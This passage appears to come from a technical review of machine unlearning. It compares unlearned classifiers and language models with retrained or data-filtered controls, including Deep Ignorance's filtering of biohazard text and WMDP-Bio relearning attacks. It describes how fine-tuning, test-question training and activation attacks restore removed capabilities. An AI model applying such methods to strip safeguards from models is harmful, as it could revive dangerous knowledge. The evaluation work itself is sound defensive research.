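A model can pick up a class from no examples, probably because the attack teaches it to answer "none of the above". Dehghani and colleagues found that classifiers are less confident about photographs of a forgotten class than about those of retained classes that they classify correctly. If only one class is missing, "none of the above" means almost the same as that class. When five CIFAR-100 classes were missing, the attack had to guess which uncertain features belonged to which class, and the retrained model scored zero.

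Dehghani and colleagues use the retrained model as a control. They give each model a relearning score, which combines the accuracy gained on the missing class with the accuracy kept on the others, and subtract the retrained model's score for the same class. On CIFAR-10, the attack restored an average of 95.2 per cent accuracy after DELETE, far above the control's 32.7. After SCRUB it restored 33.2 per cent, about the same as the control. Without the control, both results would look like evidence that the model had retained information about the missing class.

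Their main table, however, gives only the largest excess over the control among the ten classes, which for SCRUB was 0.12. If relearning were exactly as easy after unlearning as in the control, and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one of ten independent differences would be positive 1,023 times out of 1,024. Small positive values in this table are therefore weak evidence that relearning is easier than in the control, though DELETE's 0.75 is far too large to dismiss in this way.

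Dehghani and colleagues also repeated the five-photograph attack of Ha and colleagues. Their retrained CIFAR-10 models averaged only 10.5 per cent accuracy on the missing class, compared with 58.7 per cent in the original experiment. Ha and colleagues measured accuracy on training photographs and Dehghani and colleagues on test photographs, but this shouldn't matter because a retrained model has seen neither. The choice of class can't explain the gap either, because none of the ten classes scored above 17.8 per cent in the repetition. The strength of the blend is a more likely cause, given how much it changed the results in the original experiment, and the two groups may also have trained their models differently. A retrained model's vulnerability can therefore vary widely, even for one network design and one dataset.

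### Features learned from other classes

Both attacks work on a retrained model only if the features it learned from other classes are also useful for the missing one. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a linear probe, by freezing everything except the last layer and training a new last layer on the full dataset, including the missing class. The following table shows how many photographs of the missing class the retrained model recognised with the probe and with each attack. TinyImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes.

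| Test of the retrained model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photographs, Dehghani and colleagues | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Five photographs, Dehghani and colleagues | 10.5% | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| Five photographs, Ha and colleagues | 58.7% | 44.6% (ten classes missing) | 31.0% (ten classes missing) |
| All training photographs, Gao and colleagues | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |

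Random guessing would give 10, 1 and 0.5 per cent. The features of a network that never saw an aeroplane are evidently good enough to separate most aeroplanes from birds and ships. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer, the tendency of features learned for one task to be useful for others. The probe trains on all 5,000 aeroplanes, so it measures how useful the features are, but not how few examples an adversary needs. With only five photographs, the attack recovers anywhere from very little of the class to most of it, depending on the dataset and the attack's settings.

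Better features probably make relearning easier. Ha and colleagues also ran their attack on two vision transformers. The original versions of these models scored only about 71 per cent on test photographs of the retained classes, compared with 94 per cent for ResNet-18. After the attack, the retrained transformers recognised 14 and 27 per cent of photographs from the missing class. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just two such models.

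Gao and colleagues found that many unlearning methods remove a class mostly by changing the last layer. Applying random relabelling to the last layer alone cut accuracy on the missing CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept accuracy on the others at 93.4 per cent, while every feature stayed the same. When they applied random relabelling to the whole model, a probe recovered 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 per cent for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100 with one class missing, though, all seven unlearning methods scored below the retrained model, and so did the original model, at 75.0 per cent. A high probe score alone is therefore no evidence that an unlearned model still holds information about the missing class.

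Gao and colleagues then tied each class's vector to the average of its features, so that a method could not hide a class by changing only the last layer. In their table, only one of the five combinations with this change had lower probe accuracy than the retrained model in every setting, although they write that the change lowered it below that level consistently. Random relabelling with the change still scored 85.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. The one consistent combination scored 31.2 per cent there, but it still recognised 12.9 per cent of the missing class without any probe and lost about three points on the retained classes.

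### Comparing unlearned models with ten retrained ones

Retrained models also differ from one another, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten of them for *Erased, but Not Gone*. They compared networks using a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same photographs in the same way and decreases as the arrangements differ more. For photographs of the missing class, pairs of retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. An eleventh retrained model, kept aside as a check, averaged 0.80 against the ten. All seven unlearning methods scored below the range for retrained pairs.

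Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on five photographs of the missing class until the models recognised at least 90 per cent of that class's test photographs. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, POUR-D changes the features directly, and Amnesiac is a form of random relabelling.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
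|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned faster than any of the retrained models and lost less of their other abilities, so they fail the relative standard in this test. The SCRUB result is less informative because a model can recognise every aeroplane by calling every photograph an aeroplane, and an accuracy of zero on the retained classes means it was doing roughly that. The retrained models had also lost much of their accuracy when they reached the threshold. Still, each epoch is one pass through five photographs, so even 48 epochs show the model only 240 images, counting repeats, which is very little training on which to base an absolute standard.

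Features that differ from those of a retrained model do not always make relearning easier. Amnesiac had a similarity score of 0.09 with the retrained models, one of the lowest, yet it never relearned the class within the experiment's budget. SCRUB was the closest to retraining in a linear probe, at 46.0 per cent compared with 45.1 for retraining, but its similarity score was only 0.52. Comparing features can show that a model was not retrained, but it doesn't replace testing the model with a relearning attack.

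The retrained model's 45.1 per cent is also much lower than the 77.4 per cent that Gao and colleagues found on the same dataset. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten epochs with a small learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. Their CIFAR-10 models started from a network already trained on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs, rather than from random weights. CIFAR-100 has no aeroplane class, so the control was still never trained on the forget set, but the features it learned from a hundred extra classes affect how fast it relearns.

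### From classifiers to language models

For the relative standard, the classifier experiments test methods without a certificate. They can't test the theorem for exact unlearning, because the retrained model is what exact unlearning produces. They show that ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of relearning. A model unlearned with SCRUB and a retrained model can both score 50 per cent on the same unusual aeroplanes, then differ by almost 50 points after the same further training.

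The retrained model's own results are the ones that matter for the absolute standard. It did not learn the unusual photographs by training on other photographs, because each has to be learned separately, but it could often learn a whole class from a handful of examples. By analogy, a retrained language model should not recover a deleted birthday by training on other people's birthdays, but one retrained without a branch of biology could still use the rest of biology to help it learn that branch.

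The analogy between classifiers and language models is loose, and relearning could be harder or easier in language models than these figures suggest. A classifier needs only one new vector to name a class, whereas a dangerous skill may consist of thousands of separate facts and steps that five documents could not supply, which would make relearning harder. But language models also train on far more varied data and can combine what they know, which would make it easier. Siddiqui and colleagues chose classifiers to exclude this kind of inference and to have a forget set with a clear boundary. A developer who wants to remove a topic from a language model can do neither, so the speed at which a retrained language model relearns has to be measured on language models.

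## Experiments with small language models retrained without chosen data

Small language models take little enough compute that researchers can train them twice, once with the forget set and once without it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to examine a common aim of unlearning for language models, which is to match the outputs of a model that never saw the forget set. The earlier example with two weights showed that models with identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds, and Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks.

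### Matching a retrained model's outputs

In one experiment, a model with 100 million weights trained on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the skill to remove, so the retrained model had the same design but learned only from the English text. In another, a model with 300 million weights trained for 1,000 steps on arithmetic problems mixed with English. The skills to remove were multiplication and division, which the original model got right 86.8 per cent of the time. The retrained model learned from more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

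Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model to copy the retrained one. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and the fine-tuning brought the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities close to zero on both the forget data and the retained data. They also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the retrained model in the same way. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that copies is called the student.

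All three models now behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each one for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic and English. They repeated this with ten learning rates and took the adversary's best result at each point. The student that started from the original weights relearned quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the retrained model. This gap appeared at every learning rate, though they plot it without giving a number for its size.

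The retrained model had seen only half as much text as the original, which might by itself have made it slower to learn. This explanation is less likely because the random-start student was also slow, even though it had processed both the English and the Korean text, with the retrained model's predictions as its targets. Most likely, the original weights still held much of what the first model had learned about Korean. A certificate on outputs would therefore not have protected a model that started from those weights against fine-tuning, even if its outputs had matched the retrained model's perfectly.

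The experiment tests the absolute standard only against an attack with little training data. The original model learned Korean from about a billion tokens, and the attack used less than 1 per cent of that. An adversary with a billion tokens could teach the retrained model Korean.

### Starting again from random weights

A developer who wants to avoid retraining has no retrained model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the original model and distilled the result into a student network that started with random weights. One of their unlearning methods trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given forget data. Ten steps of this training cut the score on multiplication and division from 86.8 to 1.3 per cent, and the score on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent. The unlearned model relearned quickly, but its student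 relearned much more slowly. In some experiments, students relearned nearly as slowly as the retrained model.

The student starts with no knowledge of multiplication, so anything it learns about it has to come from the unlearned model's outputs, which can still carry some of the skill. When Lee and colleagues used an unlearning method that left 6.8 per cent accuracy on multiplication and division, the student resisted relearning less well. Distillation gives no certificate because nobody has bounded how much information about the forget set the outputs contain. Distillation also took as many training steps as the original pretraining, but the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas a developer who retrains has to find every document to leave out.

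To save computation too, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of replacing it. If w stands for its weights and N for random noise, the student starts from

(1 − α) · w + αβN

where α sets how far the old weights shrink and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the student keeps the old weights, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage. They scored resistance to relearning on a scale from 0 for the unlearned model to 1 for the retrained one, which is a direct measure of the relative standard. At the strongest setting, the method matched the retrained model with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Like the noise-based method of Siddiqui and colleagues, it has no certificate.

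The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with two billion weights. With α = 0.25, the repaired model scored 49 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 55 per cent before. With α = 0.6, it scored 25 per cent, no better than guessing among four options. Lee and colleagues distilled on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the text that Gemma was trained on. They expect a developer with more computing power could repair more of the damage.

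*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by one member of the team, argues that a network stores a capability in the same weights that support many others, so removing it robustly after training will probably always take a lot of compute. Two small experiments can't establish this, but Gunn's proof about "re-training in disguise" supports a similar conclusion for certificates that hold for every training algorithm. Neither argument rules out methods that developers prepare for before training, such as sharded retraining. The essay is more optimistic about training methods that confine a topic to chosen weights from the start.

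### A relearning test that retrained models fail

Relearning can also test whether unlearning damaged the rest of the model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built such a test around invented facts. They used nine open language models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion weights, and ran each with five random seeds, for a total of 45 cases. In each case, they taught the model four facts to forget and four to retain, mixed with Wikipedia text. The retrained model started from the same public model and went through the same training without the four forget facts. They included the facts to retain so that a developer could not solve the task trivially by going back to the public model.

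The test sends an unlearned model on a round trip:

1. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the four forget facts for about 75 steps, so that it learns them again.
2. Compare its outputs with the original model's on the retained facts and on Wikipedia text.
3. Pass the model if the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.5 nats.

If unlearning removed only the facts, relearning them should return the model to roughly where it started. If unlearning also damaged other knowledge, that damage should remain after relearning. The test therefore measures the side effects of unlearning, not how fast the model relearns.

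Yang and Yeung combined this requirement with two others. A model's loss on the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats, and reworded versions of the forget facts could not be significantly more familiar to it than invented facts it had never been trained on. Only three of 820 unlearned models met all three requirements. Yang and Yeung then ran the same tests on the retrained model and the original model.

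| Requirement | Retrained model passes | Original model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Forget facts no more familiar than unseen ones | 43 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Loss on retained facts at most 0.5 | 11 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Round trip at most 0.5 | 7 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All three | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The original model usually failed the round trip, even though unlearning had not damaged it. After further training on facts it already knew, its median divergence from its earlier state was 0.92 nats. Most of this was drift from the fine-tuning, because the divergence rose almost steadily with the number of steps. With 15 steps instead of 75, three of the five model families stayed below 0.5 nats, and the GPT-2 models fell to 0.05. The OLMo-2 model stayed between 1.4 and 2.1 however short the training was. The limit on the loss was also too strict, since the original model's median loss on the retained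 facts was 1.20.

A developer who had honoured the deletion request by retraining would thus have failed the full set of tests in 44 of 45 cases. Absolute tests can still be useful, depending on their purpose. If a fixed threshold is supposed to detect information left over from the forget set, a retrained model must be able to pass it, since that model contains no such information. If the threshold is a safety requirement, such as at least 1,000 steps to relearn a topic, a retrained model's failure is a valid result and shows that leaving out the data is not enough. In either case, someone has to run the test on a retrained model to know what a failure means.

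### Setting thresholds by repeated retraining

Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on the retrained model. To measure how much retrained models differ from one another, they repeated the retraining three times for one case in each family and compared how probable each forget fact was under the different models. Ninety per cent of the differences were within 0.82 nats in the most consistent family and within 2.92 nats, a factor of about 19 in probability, in the least consistent. The median across families was 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5.

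The family's gap became the tolerance for the new tests. An unlearned model had to come within that tolerance of the retrained model on reworded forget facts. Its loss on the retained facts could exceed the original model's by no more than the tolerance. Its round-trip divergence could exceed the original model's by no more than the tolerance plus a margin for differences between retraining runs. Subtracting the original model's divergence removes the drift that fine-tuning causes in every model.

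Under these rules, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of those 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the widest tolerance because its retrained models varied most. When Yang and Yeung applied the narrowest tolerance to every family, only four models passed. Noisier retraining makes this kind of test easier to pass without making the unlearning any better. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that three runs are very few for estimating a tolerance.

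None of the 38 has passed a test of relearning speed. The original plan was to reject models that relearned the facts too quickly, but Yang and Yeung had not saved the learning curves they needed to apply that rule afterwards. This matters because a model can pass tests of its outputs with its knowledge intact. To demonstrate this, they added a large fixed penalty on the tokens of the forgotten answers to the original model and changed nothing else. In 12 of 45 cases, this model passed every recalibrated test that used only outputs.

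Even a fair comparison of outputs can give different results depending on which questions are tested. Yang and Yeung also judged unlearned models by how closely they matched the retrained model on the wordings used in training and unlearning. Models that did well by this measure still gave reworded versions of the forget facts a much higher probability than facts they had never learned, by an average of 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17.

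### Benign fine-tuning with a retrained control

A retrained control is easiest to interpret when the fine-tuning is benign. If the new data don't contain the removed knowledge, a model that never had that knowledge should not acquire it, and any recovery must come from the unlearned model's weights.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* ran this comparison on TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The experimenters unlearned ten authors from Llama-2-7B and tested whether the model could still give an author's full name from details such as place and date of birth. They fine-tuned the unlearned model either on other questions about the same ten authors or on requests for the full names of other authors. The control was a Llama model trained only on the remaining 190 authors. The table shows how often each model gave the exact name.

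| Fine-tuning steps | Retrained model, either set | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, other authors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Other authors' names give no information about the forgotten ones, so the unlearned model must have kept the forgotten names. The experimenters confirmed this without fine-tuning by supplying the opening of the answer, "The full name of the fictitious author born in ... is", which an unlearned model completed with the right name about 90 per cent of the time. Unlearning had mainly suppressed this standard opening, and fine-tuning on other authors' names restored it. When the experimenters reworded the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the same technique recovered 30 per cent of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none after more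 steps.

The questions about the same authors are not strictly benign. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and gives the answer, Kuwait City, while the test asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City. The training data therefore contain the name and the birthplace in the opposite order from the test, but the control shows that the model did not learn the answer from them, at least within 47 steps.

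*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also disputes the finding by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, that closely related text undoes more of the unlearning. It points out that their sets of text differed in size, so a single pass through a larger set meant more training steps. When models were trained for equal numbers of steps and compared by their best results during training, most of the difference disappeared. For knowledge of Harry Potter, even meaningless placeholder Latin undid about as much of the unlearning as text about the character.

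Placeholder text can't teach a model about Harry Potter, but the score in that comparison measured how much the model's wording overlapped with the original model's answers. If unlearning had left a model writing nonsense, its score could rise just because it started writing normal sentences again. In another Harry Potter test, Llama-2-7B was trained on quiz questions about other fictional worlds after unlearning, and it sometimes scored higher than it had before unlearning. Relearning can't recover more knowledge than the model originally had, so part of the gain must have another source, possibly practice at answering quiz questions. Llama had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining, so a proper control would have required pretraining it again without that material. Hu, Kale and colleagues say such comparisons are typically impractical for large language models.

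### New teaching mistaken for recovery

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by restoring old knowledge or by teaching it the answers from scratch. Phi-1.5 had never seen TOFU, so its gain described earlier clearly came from new learning. Feng and colleagues conclude from this gain that TOFU's forget and retain sets are linked, although each fictitious author in the dataset is supposed to be independent of the rest.

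That seems to conflict with the control in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, which learned no names. The form of the test probably explains the difference. Feng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and a model that has learned how TOFU's authors are typically named may pick the most plausible option, but it has little chance of producing a complete invented name without options to choose from. Yang and Yeung's results also suggest that the remaining data helps a model predict forgotten answers. A model retrained without a tenth of TOFU had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on new questions that none of the models had learned. Many TOFU answers repeat the question and follow a fixed pattern, so a model can predict much of an answer without knowing the fact in it.

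A retrained control separates recovering old knowledge from learning new data. Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained model both score 30 per cent on a removed topic. After the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores 60 and the retrained model 45. The retrained model had nothing to recover, so its 15-point gain measures how much it learned from the new data. The unlearned model gained 15 points more, which is evidence of knowledge left in its weights.

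The subtraction assumes that both models learn new material equally well. If unlearning damaged the model, it may learn less from the new data than the control does, which would make the estimate of recovered knowledge too low. The control also needs prior training on the retain set. Phi-1.5 had not been trained on TOFU, so it had more to learn about the dataset's style than a model already trained on the other authors.

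When no retrained model exists for comparison, the amount of data used in the attack gives some indication of whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it anew. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, almost the 64.4 it had before unlearning. Five examples can't contain the answers to about 400 questions, so most of the gain was probably recovery of knowledge the model still had. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little new information to the model as possible and state a limit on how much attackers may add.

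This recommendation makes sense for the relative standard, which measures what unlearning left behind, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the absolute standard. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't care whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge or taught it for the first time, so a safety test should let the attacker use all the data a real attacker could get.

The scoring method matters for both standards. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models of Feng and colleagues regained most of their accuracy when scored by which answer letter they gave the highest probability, but some did not when scored by the probability of the answer's full text. Relearning also took fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A comparison with a retrained model should therefore cover several formats, because two models can score equally low in one format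 and differ in another.

### How many retrained models a comparison needs

A single retrained model is enough when the gap is large and chance can hardly affect the control's score. A retrained model is unlikely to produce the author name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti by chance, so a second control would almost certainly have scored zero as well. Chance affects relearning speed more. If one retrained model takes 100 steps and the unlearned model takes 85, the difference might be a trace of the forget set or ordinary variation between training runs. Yang and Yeung's repeated retraining shows that this variation can be large, even for small models and four facts.

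Training more retrained models gives a better estimate of the normal range of relearning times, but a result inside that range is still weak evidence that unlearning succeeded. Suppose retrained models need anywhere from 80 to 140 steps to relearn a topic, and models produced by an unlearning method always need 82. Each unlearned model would fall within the range, but relearning would still be easier on average than after retraining. The method would therefore fail a comparison of the two distributions, which is how exact and certified unlearning are defined.

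Checking a strong certificate in this way would take thousands of models. If ε = 0.1 and relearning succeeds in half of all runs on the retrained reference model, the certificate allows a success rate of up to 54.8 per cent on the unlearned model. An 80 per cent chance of detecting even that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level would require training and attacking about 1,700 unlearned models and as many retrained ones. Experiments of this size are possible only for very small models, so for larger ones, any assurance that ε is small has to come from the proof.

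## Experiments with large language models pretrained without a topic

Nobody can pretrain the thousands of large language models needed to check a certificate, but researchers have pretrained a few on data with one topic removed, a method called data filtering. They removed the topic before pretraining because models acquire most of their core knowledge at that stage, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

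### How filtering relates to exact unlearning

Filtering a set of documents, the forget set, out of the training data produces a model from the same distribution as training on everything and then exactly unlearning those documents. The filtered model is the retrained model, so attacks on it show how well exact unlearning would resist the same attacks.

Developers want to remove a topic, but a filter can only approximately identify the documents that belong to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million web documents to remove the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests. Their strong filter dropped any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million.

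Many of the removed documents were harmless. In two labelled test collections, only 58 and 44 per cent of the documents that the list flagged were about the topic, and the share was probably even lower in the web data. In another version, a classifier removed only the flagged documents that it rated at least 50 per cent likely to be relevant, or 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents.

The list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in the labelled collections, but it may have caught a smaller share of those on the web. The relevant documents in the collections were research papers of the kind that had supplied the terms, rewritten versions of such papers, and web pages that the list had already flagged, so the collections could not include a relevant web page that the list had missed. Even if the figure holds for the whole web, and 1 per cent of the documents are relevant, about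 80,000 relevant documents stayed in the training data.

Even a small amount of text on a topic can matter if the filter misses it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. When they deliberately mislabelled a small share of their own data, filtering became much less effective. As described earlier, a filtered model can also infer part of a topic from the harmless documents that remain.

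### Scores before fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific text, which was also filtered. The weak filter used only the list on the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final mixture the classifier restored some flagged documents. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

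WMDP-Bio was an unreliable measure of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when given only the answer options. The experimenters therefore scored the other 868 questions separately. They also used a version that hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. Chance is 25 per cent in every row of the table.

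| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 questions answerable from the options | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| WMDP-Bio with options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

The strongly filtered model does no better than guessing when the answer options are hidden. Its higher score when they are visible may reflect some remaining knowledge of biology, or it may come from tricks for picking plausible answers, if these still work on the 868 questions selected to rule them out. Filtering reduced the model's general knowledge only slightly.

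For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breakers, which scramble a model's internal features for the removed topic, to the unfiltered model. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breakers worked slightly better than filtering when the prompt included the answer options and slightly worse when it didn't.

### Fine-tuning on scientific papers

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes over 24,453 papers related to the topic, totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this attack for more than ten times as long as existing safeguards applied after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. They show the scores during the attack only as curves and do not say what score would count as a successful attack. The result therefore supports the claim that filtering works better than the alternatives more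 strongly than the claim that a filtered model meets the absolute standard.

They also fine-tuned the models in the same way on Wikipedia articles. This benign fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores, but the circuit breakers quickly stopped working. The filtered model serves as the retrained control that most experiments on large language models lack. It learned nothing relevant from Wikipedia, so the model with circuit breakers must have kept the biology in its weights, and that model fails the relative standard.

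Filtering was less effective against an attack that changes the model's internal features while it processes a question, instead of changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues optimised these changes on 32 held-out questions. The attack was surprisingly effective when the prompt included the answer options, but not when it left them out. They suspect that the attack worked through general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

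### Fine-tuning on test questions

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports a much faster attack on the same strongly filtered model. The experimenters fine-tuned it on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, six per step, and scored it on the other 255. A run ended when the score passed 60 per cent, when the model's general language ability had clearly collapsed, or after 510 steps. They ran the same attack on versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model that others had treated with nine unlearning methods. The table gives the average number of steps to 60 per cent at two learning rates.

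| Model | Score at start | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly filtered model | 40.8% | Not reached in 510 (47.6%) | 126 |
| Llama after unlearning, nine methods | 20–34% | 23–70 | 20–66 |
| Llama without unlearning | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |

At the higher rate, the filtered model resisted relearning for about twice as long as the most resistant unlearned models and six times as long as the least resistant. But it lasted only 126 steps, far fewer than 10,000. By this test, a filtered model fails the absolute standard even when relearning is limited to a few hundred steps.

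### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference is the training material. A model can learn biology from scientific papers, but from test questions it can also learn how the test's writers phrase right and wrong answers. The filtered model was trained on about 760 questions in 126 steps, less than one pass through the training set. Its average score rose to 61.8 per cent, well above the 52.8 per cent that O'Brien and colleagues measured for the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the biology. The filtered model is unlikely to have learned more biology from 760 short questions than the unfiltered model learned from the 35 million documents that the filter removed.

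The version of the test used made such a gain easier, because the experimenters scored all kinds of WMDP-Bio questions, including those that a model can answer from the options alone. If the filtered model learned to answer all of those questions and did not improve on the rest, its score would rise from 39.9 to about 55 per cent. It would then need only a small improvement on the other questions to pass 60 per cent.

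An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* also tests whether the filtered model scores badly because it has had too little practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 documents containing multiple-choice questions on other subjects. On the 868 harder WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6 to 45.6 per cent and the weakly filtered one from 33.9 to 35.8. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them. Shortcuts could still explain the faster attack, because the practice questions came from a different test and the scoring left out the WMDP-Bio questions that are easiest to guess.

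Learning rates account for some of the disagreement too. O'Brien and colleagues describe their attack at a single rate, 0.00002, between the rate at which the filtered model resisted the other attack and the rate at which it did not. A real adversary would try several rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also reports that the model passed 60 per cent at the lower rate, in about 200 steps, when the experimenters used larger batches and combined ten of them in each update. They suggest that filtering may have made the gradients harder to follow. But if the 200 steps were updates rather than batches, this run used ten times as much data as the original 510 steps, which could explain the result by itself.

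The rule for ending a run also matters. With 255 questions, chance alone moves a score of 60 per cent by about three points either way, so a run that stops at the first score above 60 tends to stop at a score that chance has raised. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained for a fixed number of steps and plotted the scores along the way.

The comparison with Llama has another weakness. In ten steps, Llama without unlearning rose from 48.2 to 60.9 per cent after seeing 60 questions, which is too few to have taught it the answers. O'Brien and colleagues measured 72.4 per cent for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size without any such fine-tuning, so the ten steps probably just elicited knowledge the model already had. The filtered model came from a smaller training run and had less knowledge to elicit. The proper control is the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, but the published comparison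 gives no relearning time for it, so we can't tell how much of the filtered model's 126 steps is due to the filter.

The two experiments are therefore compatible. Filtering substantially protects against fine-tuning on papers, and a few hundred test questions can quickly raise a filtered model's score. Testing the model without answer options after the second attack would show how much biology it had learned.

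### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that a user gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed topic. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

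Exact unlearning would give the same result, because it does not remove the ability to read. A model with circuit breakers resisted even when its prompt contained the answer, because the method disrupts both how the model processes the topic and what it recalls. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models therefore addressed this weakness and made them more resistant to prompts with worked examples. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with having the abstract in the prompt.

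The test measures a fairly mild form of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool gives limited help to someone who could search for the same information. The questions don't test the more worrying case mentioned earlier, in which the model explains difficult parts or fills in a missing step. Even if they did, a model with 6.9 billion weights would be a poor guide to what larger models can do. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a removed topic from a few examples in the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends other safeguards alongside filtering.

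### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic, while preserving knowledge of the neighbouring subject of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input but it was not trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

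At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure performance before an attack, and a model that initially predicts medical text very poorly can still learn the topic quickly.

Rathi and Radford measured relearning by how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal features for the topic towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, but the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. *The 2026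 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the tenfold figure, though it evidently depends on the model, the topic and the test.

### How relearning cost changes with model size

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated this kind of experiment with models of four sizes. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20 per cent of all tokens, then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers. The table shows how many tokens of these papers a model needed to predict unseen papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The last two columns combine document filtering with either RMU after pretraining or suppression of the topic during pretraining, which the next part explains.

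| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Documents and RMU | Documents and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
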